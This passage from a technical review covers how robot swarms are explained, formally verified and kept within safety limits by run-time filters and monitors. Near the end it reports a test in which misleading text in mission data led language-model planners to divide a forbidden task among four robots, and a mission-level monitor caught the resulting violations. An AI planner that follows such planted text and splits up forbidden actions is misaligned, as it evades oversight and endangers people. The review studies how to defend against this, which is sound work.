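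These figures are for an easy case, because the search could always build the correct tree. A real flock may follow a rule that no combination of the nine motions can express. There are also at most 9³ = 729 possible trees with three motions, and the search had a budget of about 1,500 simulations, so it could have tried them all. The main difficulty was therefore probably telling similar trees apart.

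The errors support this. The method missed the random motion in 22 of the 37 trees that contained it, and in 18 of those cases it found separation instead, which makes robots avoid their neighbours. Robots that try to gather and keep apart at the same time jostle each other, and this can look like random movement.

A rule can therefore reproduce a swarm's behaviour without being the rule the robots follow. In this example, the two rules should have different effects on a lone robot, because a robot with random motion would still wander, while one with separation would have no neighbours to avoid. More footage of the same crowded swarm might never reveal the difference, so an observer has to change the conditions or wait until they change. The cockroach model had the same weakness, since it fitted ten robots well but failed for twenty.

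A readable substitute for a network can be inexact, even when engineers have the network itself and can test it in any situation they like. *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (2026) presents a learned controller tested with 10 to 100 agents. To find out how an agent divides its attention among its six nearest neighbours, the researchers trained a simpler model to predict this and applied SHAP to that model. The simpler model accounted for 62% of the variation in new data. The article acknowledges that the SHAP values therefore describe the simpler model and not the controller itself.

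### What people ask about a swarm

*Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn, 2023) surveyed 26 people with at least a year of experience in swarm robotics. About three-quarters were academics, including doctoral students, and the rest worked in industry. The survey described a swarm of drones looking for survivors after a hurricane. In one case the swarm suddenly stopped on its way, and in another it missed a casualty. The respondents suggested explanations and listed the questions they would ask to find the fault.

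| Topic | Explanations | Questions | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between robots | 24 | 18 | How many robots detected the casualties? |
| Route | 22 | 14 | Why this route and not another? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | Are the robots synchronised? |
| Division of tasks | 14 | 8 | Why does this group have this task? |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | What are the limits of the sensors? |
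| Design of the system | 5 | 6 | Did someone design it by hand or automatically? |

Most of these questions are about a particular occasion, so they cannot be answered by reading the controller's code. They focus on particular occasions partly because the survey covered two specific failures. The respondents were also experts imagining an operator's needs, so people who run swarms for a living might ask different questions.

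The experts also warned that reading an explanation in an emergency can delay the operator's reaction, and that a hundred robots can produce far more information than anyone can use. An explanation may also be out of date by the time it arrives, because messages get lost or delayed. One respondent thought it might be better to hide an explanation that no longer matches the swarm's state.

Engineers need a log to reconstruct and audit what a swarm did. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), an article on swarms in crisis management, calls this traceability and distinguishes it from explainability, which should give operators reasons that help them anticipate and intervene.

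Small robots have little memory for such a log. A basic e-puck that stored 20 sensor readings and two wheel speeds at every control step, at one byte each, would fill its 8 kB of working memory in less than 40 seconds. It would have to send its data elsewhere or record less. A network has no changes of state to record, but for a state machine, engineers could record only each change of state and the condition that triggered it. They could then read in the log that a robot stopped at a certain time because the floor was black.

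### Helping people predict learned behaviour

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) tested whether explanations help people understand groups of learning agents. The agents moved around simulated grids and completed tasks such as rescuing a victim or fighting a fire. Each agent had its own policy and could see only nearby squares.

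The method summarises a run as a diagram showing which tasks came before others. Suppose agent 1 completes A and then helps with C, while agent 2 completes B and then helps with C. The diagram puts A and B before C but does not specify the order of A and B. Software uses many such diagrams to answer questions about when agents do a task, why they don't, and what they do next. The answers use "must" for conditions that are certain and "may" for the others.

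In one study, 20 people answered questions about which agents would do which tasks and in what order. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new summaries and 3.1 with separate diagrams for each agent. In another study, 21 people predicted the agents' behaviour from written explanations, and did significantly better with the new explanations on all three types of question.

Both studies compared two ways of explaining the same learned policies. Neither included a readable controller or a group that received no explanation. Their agents had separate tasks that are easy to name, but a swarm that spreads out or gathers may have no such tasks to put in order. Even on the grids, the explanations were sometimes vague. For four agents with 19 warehouse tasks, the software marked all 153 conditions in its answer as uncertain.

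### Are readable controllers safer?

Controllers that people can read are arguably easier to check and repair. A reader can find some faults before deployment, such as the bias in Kaiser's first rule or the lack of any module that turns a robot back at the edge of a black circle. Readers can also improve a controller, as Jones and colleagues did after working out how an evolved behaviour tree solved its task. After an accident, a short log of state changes is much easier to interpret than a list of wheel speeds.

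The objection is that someone can read the robots' controllers and still not know what the swarm will do. In *Evolving mobile robots able to display collective behaviour*, Baldassarre, Nolfi and Parisi evolved simulated robots that gathered and moved together towards a light. The robots in each group had identical controllers but played different roles depending on their circumstances. Someone who reads the controller does not learn which robot will take which role, or when.

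Controllers also become harder to read as designers prepare them for more situations. Rostamnia and colleagues found that an ordinary behaviour tree usually needs a branch for each change. A short tree is easy to check, but it therefore covers few situations.

Chocolate's controllers probably performed better on real e-pucks in the 2021 comparison because they use a restricted set of behaviours and have built-in obstacle avoidance. Both features would help just as much if nobody could read the program, and nobody read and corrected the code before the comparison, so the result is not evidence that readability makes the controllers safer.

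A limited search found no experiment that tests whether people predict a swarm's behaviour better when they can read its controller. In one of the two closest studies, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants read explanations of two simulated rescue agents and judged what each would do next. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes the other, in which people watch demonstrations of a single robot and then predict its behaviour in new environments.

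Researchers could adapt that procedure to swarms by showing all participants the same videos of a swarm, giving half of them its state machine as well, and asking everyone what the swarm will do in a new arena, with twice as many robots, or with one broken robot. Because both groups would be predicting the behavior of the same controller, any consistent difference in accuracy would come from being able to read it. The researchers should score predictions about a single robot's next move separately from predictions about the group, since reading the state machine could improve only the first.

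## Proving properties before deployment

Formal verification covers every way a run might go, which testing can't, but it does so in a mathematical model rather than in the real swarm. An engineer describes the robots and their surroundings as a set of states with steps between them, writes down a property such as "no robot ever enters the black circle", and uses mathematics or exhaustive computation to find out whether the model has that property. Simulation can miss a failure that happens once in a million runs, but verification will find it if the model includes whatever causes it.

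### An equation for the whole swarm

The simplest models ignore individual robots and track what share of the swarm is doing something. Let x be the share of robots in a certain area. A robot outside enters at the rate a + bx, where a stands for wandering in by chance and b for how strongly the robots already there attract others. A robot inside leaves at the rate c. The share then changes as

dx/dt = (1 − x)(a + bx) − cx

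It settles where arrivals balance departures. With a = 0.01 and c = 0.1 per second, this happens at 54% if b = 0.2 and at 27% if b = 0.1. These rates are illustrative, not measured, but a designer can use such an equation to see that halving the attraction halves the gathering, and that with the stronger attraction an empty area fills to 50% in about 35 seconds.

Roboticists have used equations of this kind since the 1990s. Francesca and colleagues cite Martinoli and colleagues, who used such equations to guide how they wrote controllers for a clustering task and tested the result on up to ten small robots.

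The equation describes an average, so it works better for a thousand robots than for twenty. With b = 0.2 and 20 robots, it settles at 10.8 robots in the area. If each robot instead enters and leaves at random at the same rates, the number keeps changing. On average about ten robots are inside, but 8% of the time there are five or fewer, and 7% of the time there are 15 or more. A mission that needs at least six robots in the area would therefore have too few 8% of the time, even though the equation predicts that there are always enough once the number has settled.

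### Computing a probability instead of sampling it

Probabilistic model checking keeps the randomness. The engineer supplies the states, the probability of each step between them, and a property written in a formal language such as PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). For example,

P=? [ F≤10 moving ]

asks for the probability that a robot will be moving at some point within the next ten steps. F means "at some point" and G means "at every point". Writing P≥0.99 in place of P=? turns the question into one with a yes or no answer.

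Take a robot from the two-state machine that has stopped on black floor and restarts with probability 0.25 at each step. Let pₖ be the probability that it restarts within k steps. Then p₀ = 0 and

pₖ = 0.25 + 0.75 · pₖ₋₁

Ten rounds of this give 94.4%. For a whole swarm, the software does the same calculation for every state the swarm can be in. The probability of reaching a target within k steps is the average, over all possible next states, of the probability of reaching it from there within k − 1 steps.

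The number of states is the main obstacle. Twenty robots with four states each have 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, joint states. Konur, Dixon and Fisher's *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* gives the limit of the model checker PRISM as about 10 billion. If all the robots run the same controller, the engineer can record just the number of robots in each state. That leaves 1,771 possibilities for 20 robots and 176,851 for 100.

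A model that only counts the robots in each state doesn't record which robot is in which state or where each one is. It represents ten stopped robots the same way whether they stand in one cluster or in five pairs, and it counts a robot that has dead motors but still signals along with the working ones. Adding positions makes the model much larger. On a grid of 25 cells, each robot has 100 combinations of state and cell, so 20 robots have about 2 × 10²² possibilities even if the model only counts how many robots are in each combination.

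### A foraging swarm in PRISM

Konur and colleagues modelled robots that search for food, grab it, carry it home, return without it or rest. Searching uses energy and food supplies it, and the swarm starts with 2 million units of energy. In one version, food becomes scarcer over time. The researchers used the model checker PRISM to confirm that with 100 to 500 robots the energy never falls below 1.9 million units in any run of the model, which a handful of simulations could not have established.

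They also asked whether the swarm would have at least its starting energy at every moment from 2,000 seconds on. PRISM returned a probability of 0.59. This looks closer to the share of settings in which the swarm meets that condition than to one swarm's chance of success, because the calculation covered every chance of finding food from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, and every swarm size from 100 to 500. In their simulations, energy fell when the chance of finding food was below 0.5 and rose when it was above.

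The model makes two large simplifications. At each step it moves the expected number of robots between states, rounded to whole robots, so it leaves out much of the random variation that the equation also leaves out. It also ignores the time robots spend avoiding each other. The result for 500 robots therefore holds only for robots that never get in each other's way.

The same team developed the approach further in *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking* (Konur, Dixon and Fisher, 2012). When a model is too large to check exhaustively, statistical model checking uses many random runs to estimate the probability that a property holds, so the result is again subject to the limits of sampling. Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt used both methods in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming* to check an algorithm for flying robots that search for a target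 at an unknown location.

Chocolate's controllers seem well suited to model checking because each is already a probabilistic state machine with at most four states, but they contain only some of the probabilities that model checking needs. In the two-state machine, the chance of restarting is written in the program, while the chance of driving onto black floor depends on the arena and on where the other robots are. Somebody has to estimate that second chance, usually from simulation, for every new controller the search produces.

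### Every swarm size at once

A property proved for 20 robots may not hold for 19 or 40. The aim of parameterised verification is to prove a property for every swarm size. This problem is undecidable in general, so no procedure can solve it for all swarms, but some procedures work for some swarms.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, use a model even coarser than a count. It follows one robot or a few exactly. For all the others together, it records only which states at least one of them is in, so the model stays finite however many robots there are. The procedure has three stages:

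1. Check the property in this coarse model, which can do everything that a swarm of any size can do. If the property holds here, it holds for every size.
2. If it fails, the failure may be false, because the coarse model also allows combinations that no real number of robots could produce. Look for a cutoff, meaning a size beyond which adding robots makes no difference to properties of this kind.
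3. Check every size up to the cutoff separately.

The second stage may never end, because some swarms have no cutoff.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep robots within wireless range of each other. A robot that loses contact turns around, and when it regains contact it makes a random 90° turn and drives on. They checked whether every robot regains contact infinitely often. Earlier work had found that this could fail with three robots, but had not settled whether a larger swarm would do better.

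The software found a cutoff of three in about nine minutes, so the property fails for every swarm of three or more. In the three-robot example, two robots set off east and one sets off west. The lone robot loses contact, turns round and follows the others at the same speed, so it never catches up. Checking sizes one by one could not have settled the question. The check for five robots took 197 seconds, and the check for seven ran out of time.

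Some behaviour appears only in a large enough group, so requiring it at every size is too strict. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, also from 2015, Kouvaros and Lomuscio give a procedure for finding a threshold above which a property always holds or always fails, and prove that it always finds one for the swarms it covers. The procedure calculates how many robots are needed to produce every kind of behaviour relevant to the property in the coarse model. For the beta algorithm, another rule for gathering, the threshold was 16. The property fails at that size, so no swarm of 16 or more is certain to end up in one permanently connected cluster. They left a tool implementing the procedure to later work.

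These proofs depend on strict conditions. All robots run the same program and move between the cells of a small grid whose opposite edges join. The grid is 5 by 5 in both examples. A robot can react to the kinds of action its neighbours take but not directly to how many neighbours take them, although a model can include a count up to a fixed limit. Chocolate's conditions on the number of neighbours would need such a count.

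Several robots can also share a cell, so "every size" includes a thousand robots on 25 cells that never block one another. Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge that their method can't examine collision avoidance. The failure of the alpha algorithm may be partly due to the grid, since a real arena has walls and no two e-pucks drive at exactly the same speed.

### Neural network controllers

Engineers use reachability analysis for neural networks, which have no short list of states to count. The analysis starts with a region containing all possible starting positions and calculates, step by step, a region containing everywhere the robots could go. If that region never touches a forbidden area, no run in the model does either. The calculated region is usually larger than the true one, so the method can raise false alarms but should not miss a violation.

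The excess grows with the size of the network. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), this limits such proofs to networks with hundreds of neurons. Most evolved swarm controllers are well within that limit. EvoStick's network has two output neurons and 50 weights, and Kraus and Kuckling's has 128 neurons in its hidden layers. The greater difficulty for swarms is that many copies of the network react to each other.

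*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) presents a method for systems with learned dynamics and controllers, and applies it to six simulated quadrotors with 72 state variables in total. The method calculated a region enclosing the quadrotors' possible movements over 100 steps, or two seconds of flight. In the position variables, this region was on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs.

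Twenty e-pucks have only 60 variables if each is described by its position and heading. But their two-minute missions last 1,200 control steps, and smooth flight is easier to enclose tightly than sudden changes, such as a collision or a ground sensor switching from grey to black. The quadrotors also interacted in a simpler way, linked to the centre of the group as if by springs, than robots that gain and lose neighbours as they move.

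Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, extend the proofs for any number of agents to agents that are partly neural. Each agent perceives its situation through a neural network, and an ordinary program then chooses from a fixed list of actions. In their example, agents must guard a colony. In one version, guarding costs an agent one unit of health, resting restores one if somebody is on guard, and every agent loses two if nobody is. If there are two agents with two units each and both rest in the first round, they both die.

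The method reduces questions about any number of such agents to questions about a limited number, but only for properties with a fixed time horizon, such as "every agent is alive after five steps". EvoStick's controllers would need changes to fit, because they set continuous wheel speeds instead of choosing from a list.

If the networks have memory, properties with no time limit, such as "the robots always stay in the safe region", are undecidable in general, as *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) shows for groups of neural agents. Its procedures examine finite stretches of behaviour, which settles some of these properties but not all.

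Another approach trains the proof along with the controller. The proof takes the form of a certificate, a function of the system's state whose properties guarantee safety. For instance, it may be positive everywhere in the safe region and negative in the forbidden one, and the controller's actions must never let it drop below zero. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) give each robot a certificate that depends on its current neighbours. They reuse controllers and certificates in other systems built from parts with the same structure, so that training for a larger group need not start from scratch. They tested this on multi-robot coordination and on lines of vehicles, but still call formal guarantees for neural controllers in large interconnected systems a fundamental challenge.

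### Checking a model against simulations and robots

In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues compare a formal model, two simulators and real robots. They call this a corroborative approach. Their swarm works in a cloakroom at a public event. Five robots, each 25 cm across, move at random around an arena 3.7 m square. They search for three carriers, lift them from below and take them to a deposit area along one wall.

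A red zone in one corner keeps a fire exit clear, and no robot may ever enter it. At most one robot may be in the amber zone around it. Fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the deposit area for more than ten seconds, which for a swarm of five means none.

The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one with realistic physics and five on the real robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds. They filled a PRISM model with the simulation data and checked about 55 properties. The table gives the average time per trial that the swarm spent in each situation. For the simple simulator, the figure comes from the number of sampled moments in the PRISM model when a robot was in the red zone.

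| | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 14 s | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | not reported | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | not reported | 31 s | 80 s |

All three sources show that the swarm breaks the fire-exit rule, and Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that such agreement helps to justify the cost of changing the design. But this was an easy case, because the red zone covers about 11% of the floor and the robots walk at random without being programmed to avoid it, so they were bound to enter. If the swarm had broken the rule in only one run out of a hundred, five real trials would probably have shown no violations, and five trials without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

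The sources differ on how serious the violation is. Even the detailed simulator underestimated the time in the red zone by more than a third, and the time with several robots in the amber zone by a factor of four. The real-world figures are also incomplete, because the cameras lost sight of robots underneath carriers. The cameras recorded 79% to 90% of positions, and once lost a robot for almost 23 seconds.

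The formal model could not correct the simulators' errors, because its numbers came from the simulators. PRISM found a robot in the red zone in 14 of the model's states, or 7%. This implies about 200 states in total, one for each sampled moment of the averaged trials. Searching every state covers the averaged record, but not all the robots' possible behaviour.

Building the model still revealed problems nobody was looking for. In the simple simulator, robots spent more time avoiding obstacles than searching or carrying, which could leave them dodging each other indefinitely. The verification engineers also noticed that this simulator had no separate state for dropping off a carrier, and the designers added one.

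### Starting from the property

Trying to prove a controller's properties after the search may only reveal that the controller is unsuitable. In property-driven design, which Brambilla and colleagues first presented in 2012, the designer writes the robots' program only after a model checker has confirmed the required properties in a model of the swarm. The designer then bases the program on that model and tests it in simulation and on real robots.

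The equation for the share of robots in an area illustrates this. If at least half the swarm must be inside once the share has settled, then with a = 0.01 and c = 0.1 the attraction b must be at least 0.18. If a swarm of 20 may have five or fewer robots inside at most 1% of the time, b = 0.2 is not enough, but b = 0.3 reduces that time to about 0.5%. The designer knows both figures before writing any code. The hard part is finding a rule for the individual robot that produces the required b on a real floor, because the model checker does not supply one.

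Supervisory control theory goes further and computes part of the controller. The designer describes what a robot can do and what it must not do as two sets of states and events, and an algorithm derives a supervisor that blocks any event leading to a violation. According to Francesca and colleagues, Lopes and colleagues used this method in 2014 to make robots separate into groups, and tested it with 26 e-pucks and with 42 Kilobots. The guarantee covers the events in the description, so a rule such as "do not switch to stop while carrying an item" is easy to enforce, but a requirement such as "half the swarm gathers here" is not.

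According to Francesca and colleagues, supervisory control and property-driven design both require extensive knowledge of the domain. Neither method could therefore replace the software in Fiorella's van. An automatic search could still borrow from them by discarding every candidate whose model fails the check. With thousands of candidates per design, that would require a trustworthy, automatic way to build a model from a controller. Abeywickrama and colleagues have a related goal for future work, which is to write a program that sets a swarm's parameters to satisfy given formal properties.

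### The match between model and robots

Every proof in this field shows that a property holds if the robots behave as the model does. That condition is a claim about motors, floors and radio links, and only measurement can support it, so the reality gap still applies.

Engineers can make the claim easier to satisfy by giving the model ranges instead of exact numbers. If they know only that b lies between 0.1 and 0.2, the equation for the area still implies that the share settles between 27% and 54%. A wider range is more likely to include the real robots' value but supports a weaker conclusion. Ranges don't help with anything the model leaves out, such as avoidance in the foraging swarm or the robot with dead motors, which a count can't distinguish from the others.

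Few researchers make the measurements. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) surveyed 330 papers that presented new methods for controlling swarms, verifying them or assigning them tasks. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and only 1% included one with more than three drones. They also ran a verification method on eight drones to check for collisions in flight, and found that its success depended heavily on how well its assumptions matched the details of the hardware. Even after they simplified the original Python program, it was too slow for the drones' small computers.

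## Enforcing limits while the swarm runs

Engineers can leave a controller as the search produced it and place a separate program, a safety filter, between the controller and the motors. At every control step, the filter checks the proposed action against limits that people wrote and replaces any action that would violate them with one that doesn't. Penalties in the score only discourage violations, and a proof made before deployment applies to a particular controller. The same filter can work with many controllers, including one that a language model has just written.

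The Robotarium, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, relies on a filter because strangers program its robots over the internet. Pickem, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium*, explain that visitors should be free to try almost anything without being able to break the robots. The laboratory aims to run around the clock, so even a small chance of collision would almost certainly lead to one eventually.

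### Slowing down before the limit

The Robotarium's filter uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the robots respect a limit and zero at the limit itself. For two robots that must not collide, h can be the distance between them minus the smallest distance allowed. The filter permits only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −k · h

so h may shrink, but never faster than a constant k times its current value.

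Suppose the centres of two e-pucks are 0.30 m apart, the minimum distance is 0.10 m and k is 1 per second. Then h is 0.20 m, and the robots may approach each other at no more than 0.20 m/s. At full speed they would approach each other at 0.32 m/s, so the filter slows them, for example from 0.16 to 0.10 m/s each. Once they are 0.20 m apart, the limit is 0.10 m/s. The permitted speed falls to zero along with h, so in theory they never reach the minimum distance.

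Among the permitted actions, the filter picks the one closest to what the controller proposed. If ûᵢ is the velocity proposed for robot i and uᵢ the velocity it will actually have, the filter solves

minimise ‖u₁ − û₁‖² + … + ‖u_N − û_N‖², subject to all limits

Only motion towards another robot reduces h, so a robot driving past a neighbour can keep its sideways speed. At the Robotarium, a central computer solves this problem for all robots about 20 times a second, using positions from an overhead camera. Pickem and colleagues showed four robots swapping places with the filter on, and *The Robotarium* (2016) shows ten doing the same.

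The definition of h affects how cautious the filter is. The Robotarium defines h as the squared distance between two robots minus the squared minimum distance, which would limit the two e-pucks to 0.13 m/s with the same k.

The choice of k matters too. The table uses the first definition of h and two e-pucks approaching each other at full speed. The third column assumes 20 robots scattered at random over the usual 4.91 square metres, ignoring the walls. The last column gives the distance left if the filter reacts half a second late.

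| k | Filter starts to act at | Other robots within that distance, on average | Distance left after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 0.42 m | 2.1 | 0.26 m |
| 2 per second | 0.26 m | 0.8 | 0.10 m |
| 5 per second | 0.16 m | 0.3 | None, the robots have collided |

A small k makes the filter intervene often, while a large k leaves it little time to react. If k is above 10 per second, the limit can fail even without any delay, because the robots could use up more than the remaining h in a single 100 ms control step.

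The e-puck example also assumes that robots can change speed instantly. Heavier or faster robots need room to brake. If two vehicles can each brake at a rate a, they can stop within the remaining distance h only if their closing speed is at most √(4ah). Two drones that brake at 2 m/s² and have 8 m to spare can therefore approach each other at up to 8 m/s. In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016) built a filter for robots with limited acceleration and demonstrated it on four real robots of two types.

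### What the filter has to know

A filter can enforce a limit only if the robot can measure how close it is to that limit. With k at 1 per second, the e-puck's filter has to detect neighbours 0.42 m away. The distance board can do this, but the proximity sensors reach only 3 cm. Neither helps with the black circles in coverage with forbidden areas. The ground sensors detect a circle too late, so the filter would also need a map and the robot's position.

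Measurement errors reduce the safety margin. A minimum of 0.10 m between centres leaves 3 cm between the bodies of two e-pucks. If the distance board overestimates the distance by 3 cm, the robots can touch while the filter still calculates that they are within the limit. Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2019) account for sensing and motion errors in *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates*. Their filter keeps the robots safe with a chosen probability if the errors have a known maximum size. They tested it in simulation.

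Filters on separate robots also depend on each other. In the e-puck example, each robot does half of the slowing down, but a dog running at one of them would not do the other half. The robot can allow for this by doing all of the slowing down for anything that is not a robot, though it may still be in the dog's way after it stops. A robot whose filter has failed or that an attacker controls is harder to handle because it looks like a cooperating neighbour.

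### Shields and learned barriers

Shielding is a similar idea for robots that choose from a list of actions. Before the robots start, software works out every situation from which they can avoid a violation indefinitely. During the run, a shield blocks any action that would lead to any other situation. The shield therefore also keeps them out of situations that are still harmless but have no safe way out.

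*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended shields from one learning agent to several. In one example, two agents stand in neighbouring cells of a corridor, and one tries to move into the other's cell. The shield makes both stay put and penalises the agent that tried to move, so that it learns to avoid such moves. Because the shield is active throughout training, it could also protect robots during on-line design.

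The guarantee is proved only for a coarse model of the environment that people supply. The computation needed for one shield for the whole group also grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore tried several smaller shields, each covering the agents in one part of the environment. They ran all their tests in simulation, with two agents for one learning algorithm and more than four for another.

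Learned barrier functions scale to much larger groups. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) trains a graph neural network to calculate h from whatever is within a robot's sensing range. It labels simulated situations to show the network that h should be positive if the robot then stays clear of collisions for a set number of steps, often 32, and negative if the robot is in a collision. It leaves other situations unlabelled, such as when a robot has not hit anything yet but is moving too fast to stop.

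A second network learns to imitate the actions that a filter based on h would choose. After training, the robots run only this network, and no separate program checks their actions.

Zhang and colleagues prove that one valid barrier function can keep a group of any size safe. The function depends only on nearby robots, and a robot at the edge of the sensing range has no influence on it, so its value does not jump when a neighbour comes into range. But they have not proved that the network they trained is a valid barrier function, and they think such a proof may be impossible in practice. The evidence that the trained controller is safe therefore comes from measurements.

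They trained with 8 agents and simulated up to 1,024. In groups of more than 1,000, over 80% of the agents avoided collisions, so almost 200 could still have collided. They also flew up to eight small real drones, with a laptop calculating the commands for all of them. Six drones swapped places in 32 trials without a collision, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 9%.

### Deadlock

Pickem and colleagues point out that standing still always satisfies the Robotarium's collision limits. The filter can therefore always find a permitted action, but that action may keep the robots from ever finishing the mission, which is called deadlock.

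Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in simulation, where fewer of their agents reached their goals as the space became more crowded. A reinforcement learning method without a barrier function got nearly all agents to their goals, but with many more collisions. A hand-written filter with k at 0.1 was about as safe as the learned controller, but far fewer agents arrived. Another hand-written filter, which braked as hard as possible whenever no action satisfied all its limits, prevented almost every collision, but few agents arrived. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the remaining collisions happened because the proof behind that filter assumes continuous time, while the simulation ran in discrete steps.

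A filter can also interfere with safety features inside the controller. Chocolate's built-in obstacle avoidance, for example, relies on the proximity sensors. A filter that keeps e-pucks at least 0.10 m apart holds them just outside these sensors' range, so the avoidance routine never detects another robot. If two exploring robots meet head-on and the filter only reduces their wheel speeds, each controller detects no obstacle and keeps trying to drive straight ahead. Both robots then stay there until something else triggers a change of behaviour. A minimum distance of 0.08 m would leave the avoidance routine 2 cm in which to work.

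Limits can make a mission impossible. If robots had to keep their centres 0.20 m apart, at most 11 would fit on a black circle 0.6 m wide, so a swarm of 20 could not gather there.

Designers can find such problems early by running the search with the filter switched on in the simulator, so that controllers that get stuck receive low scores. The search may also produce controllers that depend on the filter, for example by driving into crowds at full speed and relying on the filter to slow the robots. Engineers then have to test the controller and filter together and keep the filter in place.

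### Eight drones outdoors

Phillips and colleagues tested a form of run-time verification, which checks a system against its limits while it operates. Every half second, each drone calculates a box that should contain all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds. It sends the box to the others by radio. If a drone finds that another drone's box overlaps its own, it brakes and hovers until the ground station tells it to continue.

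The largest tests used eight drones, on six flights. The drones were following a scripted mission when the ground station ordered all of them to the same point. Phillips and colleagues report 140 attempts to force a collision. The drones detected and avoided every collision, with an average warning of 3.2 seconds.

The abstract gives 140 as the number of individual drone flights, so drones that flew together were probably counted separately. Eight drones heading for one point share the same wind, radio conditions and software, so their flights are not independent. The 140 successes therefore probably don't show that the failure rate is below about 2%, as they would if the flights were independent.

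The main weakness was the radio link, which delivered only about 60% of the expected messages. Phillips and colleagues calculate a 99% probability (1 − 0.4⁵) that at least one of five consecutive messages gets through. This assumes that losses are independent, but interference can block several messages in a row.

Messages also arrived late. The average delay was 0.3 to 0.6 seconds in one eight-drone flight, but the longest delay in the second round of tests was almost 2.8 seconds. If every message took that long, only three could arrive within the four-second window, and the chance of receiving at least one would fall to 94%, with little time left to brake. The onboard computers were fast enough, in theory, to check almost 4,000 drones in each half-second cycle, but Phillips and colleagues expect the radio network to fail well before a swarm reaches that size.

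### Limits on the whole group

Keeping every pair of robots apart does not prevent harm that they cause as a group. For example, three of the 25 cm robots from the cloakroom experiment by Abeywickrama and colleagues could stand side by side in a 0.9 m wide doorway without touching and still block people from getting out.

A filter can enforce some properties of the whole group. *Multi-objective Compositions for Collision-Free Connectivity Maintenance in Teams of Mobile Robots* (2016) describes one that prevents collisions and keeps the group connected. But a rule like this could keep working robots near one whose motors have failed, much as the broken robot held back the light-seeking swarm in Bjerknes and Winfield's study.

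A rule for the doorway might allow at most one robot in front of it. To follow this rule, a robot has to know how many others are already there, and two robots arriving from opposite sides may both find the space empty and enter. A robot that stops in the doorway has to leave, so standing still is no longer a safe action. If other robots surround it, there may be no action that satisfies both the collision limit and the doorway rule.

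Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, monitor limits of this kind for surveillance robots whose plans come from language models. Their system has three tiers:

| Tier | What it checks |
|---|---|
| One robot | Whether it enters a restricted area, exceeds its own transmission limit or uses an unauthorised sensor |
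| Squad | Whether too many robots are in a zone, or several have the same task |
| Mission | Whether total transmissions exceed a budget, a robot enters a zone without prior permission, or actions that are allowed separately add up to something forbidden |

In the main test, misleading text in the mission data caused the planners to divide a forbidden task among four robots. Each robot's own monitor detected nothing wrong, but the mission tier detected all three resulting violations and identified the robots involved.

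The system also tracks missing reports, so if a message is lost or a robot stops reporting, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of "no violation". In 500 randomised missions with one lost report, an ordinary central monitor wrongly returned "no violation" every time, while the new system never did. Kekatos and colleagues describe such results as controlled tests of the design, not as estimates of accuracy in the field.

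When the monitor treated a robot as silent after two seconds without a report, it raised about three false warnings per mission. With a ten-second wait, it raised none but took about nine seconds to detect a jammed robot.

Most of the results come from a simple simulation of the robots' movements, and a further test used four copters in a flight simulator. No physical robots took part. The message system ran live on real software, where processing a report into a verdict typically took 3.7 milliseconds. The monitor reports violations but does not block them, so a person or another program has to act on its warnings. It also needs a central mission computer, which a swarm in the strict sense does not have.

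### Stopping the swarm

The simplest response to a warning is to stop every robot, but a swarm has no central controller to switch off, so each robot has to receive the stop command. Phillips and colleagues put a second radio on each of their eight drones for commands from the ground. If they had relied on a link that delivered only 60% of messages, one broadcast would have reached all eight less than 2% of the time. Ten broadcasts would reach all eight 99.9% of the time, but would reach all the drones in a swarm of a thousand only 90% of the time, even if losses were independent.

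Robots that miss the stop command keep reacting to those that have stopped. A stopped robot that still signals its presence can disrupt them, just as a robot with failed motors can. It should therefore also signal that it has stopped.

Engineers can also program robots to stop whenever a regular "continue" signal fails to arrive. This stops robots that have lost contact, but a radio fault can halt the whole swarm at once.

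The effect of a stop depends on the robot. An e-puck can cut power to its wheels and stay where it is. A drone that cuts its motors at a height of 20 m hits the ground about two seconds later at roughly 20 m/s. Phillips and colleagues' drones hovered instead, which gives people time to decide what to do, but only as long as the batteries last and the drones can still determine their positions. A drone flying at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² also travels another 10 m before it stops.

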